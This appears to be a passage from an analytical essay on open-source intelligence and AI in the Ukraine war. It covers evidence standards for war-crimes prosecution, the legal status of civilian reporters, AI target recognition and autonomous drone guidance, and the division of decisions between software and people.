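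SecDev sells open-source intelligence, so independent views of its value are useful. The Carnegie Endowment cites the military scholars John Nagl and Katie Crombe, who argue that such intelligence has mattered in operations because it gives commanders a live picture of the battlefield. It can also mislead them. Sherman, Ford and Patja (2025) discuss in a Lawfare podcast how war footage loses its context on social media, where an old clip or one from another front can pass for news. An army that chooses a target from such a clip may waste ammunition or kill the wrong people.

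A court needs more proof than a commander does. Investigators have to keep the original file, record everyone who has handled it, and work out where and when it was made, for example by matching buildings to satellite images and shadows to the time of day. In Bucha, near Kyiv, satellite images showed bodies lying in a street while Russian troops still held the town, which undercut Moscow's claim that Ukraine had staged the scene after they left. Such images can show that people died and who controlled the street, but to convict a particular soldier, prosecutors also need to establish who fired or gave the order.

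Ukraine has used face recognition software from Clearview to identify Russian soldiers, according to Peace Policy, a University of Notre Dame publication. The software searches a vast collection of photographs taken from the web. Peace Policy suggests that the results could be used in future war-crimes trials. But a match is a lead at best, because the software can pick a lookalike, and even a correct match doesn't show what the soldier did.

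Civilians who send reports risk their legal protection as well as their physical safety. Under the laws of war, an army may not target civilians "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's narrow interpretation of direct part, the act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or protected people, the harm must follow directly from the act, and the act must be designed to support one side to the detriment of the other. Sending the coordinates of a tank so that artillery can hit it within minutes may well qualify, but photographing a burned house for a prosecutor does not.

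A civilian who does qualify as taking part in the fighting can lawfully be targeted while doing so. If captured, that person can also be prosecuted, because civilians lack the immunity that soldiers have for ordinary acts of war. An app that lets anyone act as an observer also affects people who never report anything, because it gives an occupier an excuse to suspect everyone. A soldier at a checkpoint cannot tell by looking at a phone whether its owner uses it for air defence, and Russian troops in occupied areas have searched phones and detained people over what they found.

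### What AI does, and what people still decide

Drone crews film far more than analysts can watch. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 crews, had collected two million hours by the end of 2024. OODA Loop's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* explains why this footage is valuable for teaching software to recognise targets. People mark the tanks, guns and soldiers in thousands of frames, and a model learns to find similar shapes in new footage. Both armies use such models, which scan images much faster than a person can. This kind of intelligence sorting is close to SecDev's own business.

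AI also helps drones cope with jamming. The pilot of a small attack drone normally steers it by radio until impact, and jamming is often strongest near the target. With automated guidance, the pilot selects an object on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the signal fails. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the American think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

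Operation Spider's Web, in June 2025, combined several of these methods. Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at air bases. Pilots steered them through Russia's mobile networks. The service said some drones lost their signal and used AI to finish the mission along a planned route. That year Russian regions repeatedly switched off mobile internet to hinder drones, which caused considerable hardship for residents.

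The division of labour between people and software varies with the task:

| Task | What the system does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Searching drone video | Marks objects that look like vehicles or soldiers | Whether the object is a lawful target, and whether to attack |
| Steering the last stretch of an attack | Follows the selected object without a radio signal | Which object to attack, before the signal fails |
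| Flying on after losing contact | Follows the route and may set off the warhead | The route and the target, before launch |
| Recognising a face | Ranks stored photographs by similarity | Whether the match is right, and what it proves |

In the second and third rows, a person decides early, and nobody can reverse the decision if a school bus drives into view. The weakness in the first row is less obvious. An analyst who looks only at what the software has marked will miss whatever it overlooked, and one with only seconds to decide may approve nearly everything. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and choose targets by itself. Fedorov told Resilience Media that automated missions would be Ukraine's next step.

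A commander who launches an AI-guided drone must still distinguish soldiers from civilians. Lamensch therefore overstates the problem in *AI at War*, published by the Canadian institute where Rohozinski is a senior fellow, by warning that nobody yet governs this kind of warfare. But no treaty specifies how much human control an AI weapon requires, and investigators may struggle to establish whether a wrongful death came from a bad order, a bad model or a failed radio link. An army short of infantry also has strong reasons to send a machine first. Reporters for The Dispatch's *War Machines or Instruments of Peace?* heard the case for automation in the Kharkiv region, where it was saving Ukrainian lives.

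How much AI has changed the outcome of battles is a separate question. Michael Horowitz, speaking on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Autonomous Ukraine*, stresses that millions of drones have brought mass back to warfare. A guest on RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credited Ukraine's improved defence partly to better drone use, but much more to Ukrainian units learning to combine drones with infantry and artillery. Software that finds targets faster is of little use if the information is slow to reach gun crews.

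AI may matter more for the cyber operations that disappointed in 2022. If AI agents could break into a network and learn how it works in hours rather than months, attackers would face less of the trade-off between speed and damage that Maschmeyer described, and could replace lost access more easily. Defenders can use the same agents to find and repair weaknesses first, but finding a flaw quickly would help little if a ministry took weeks to install the fix.
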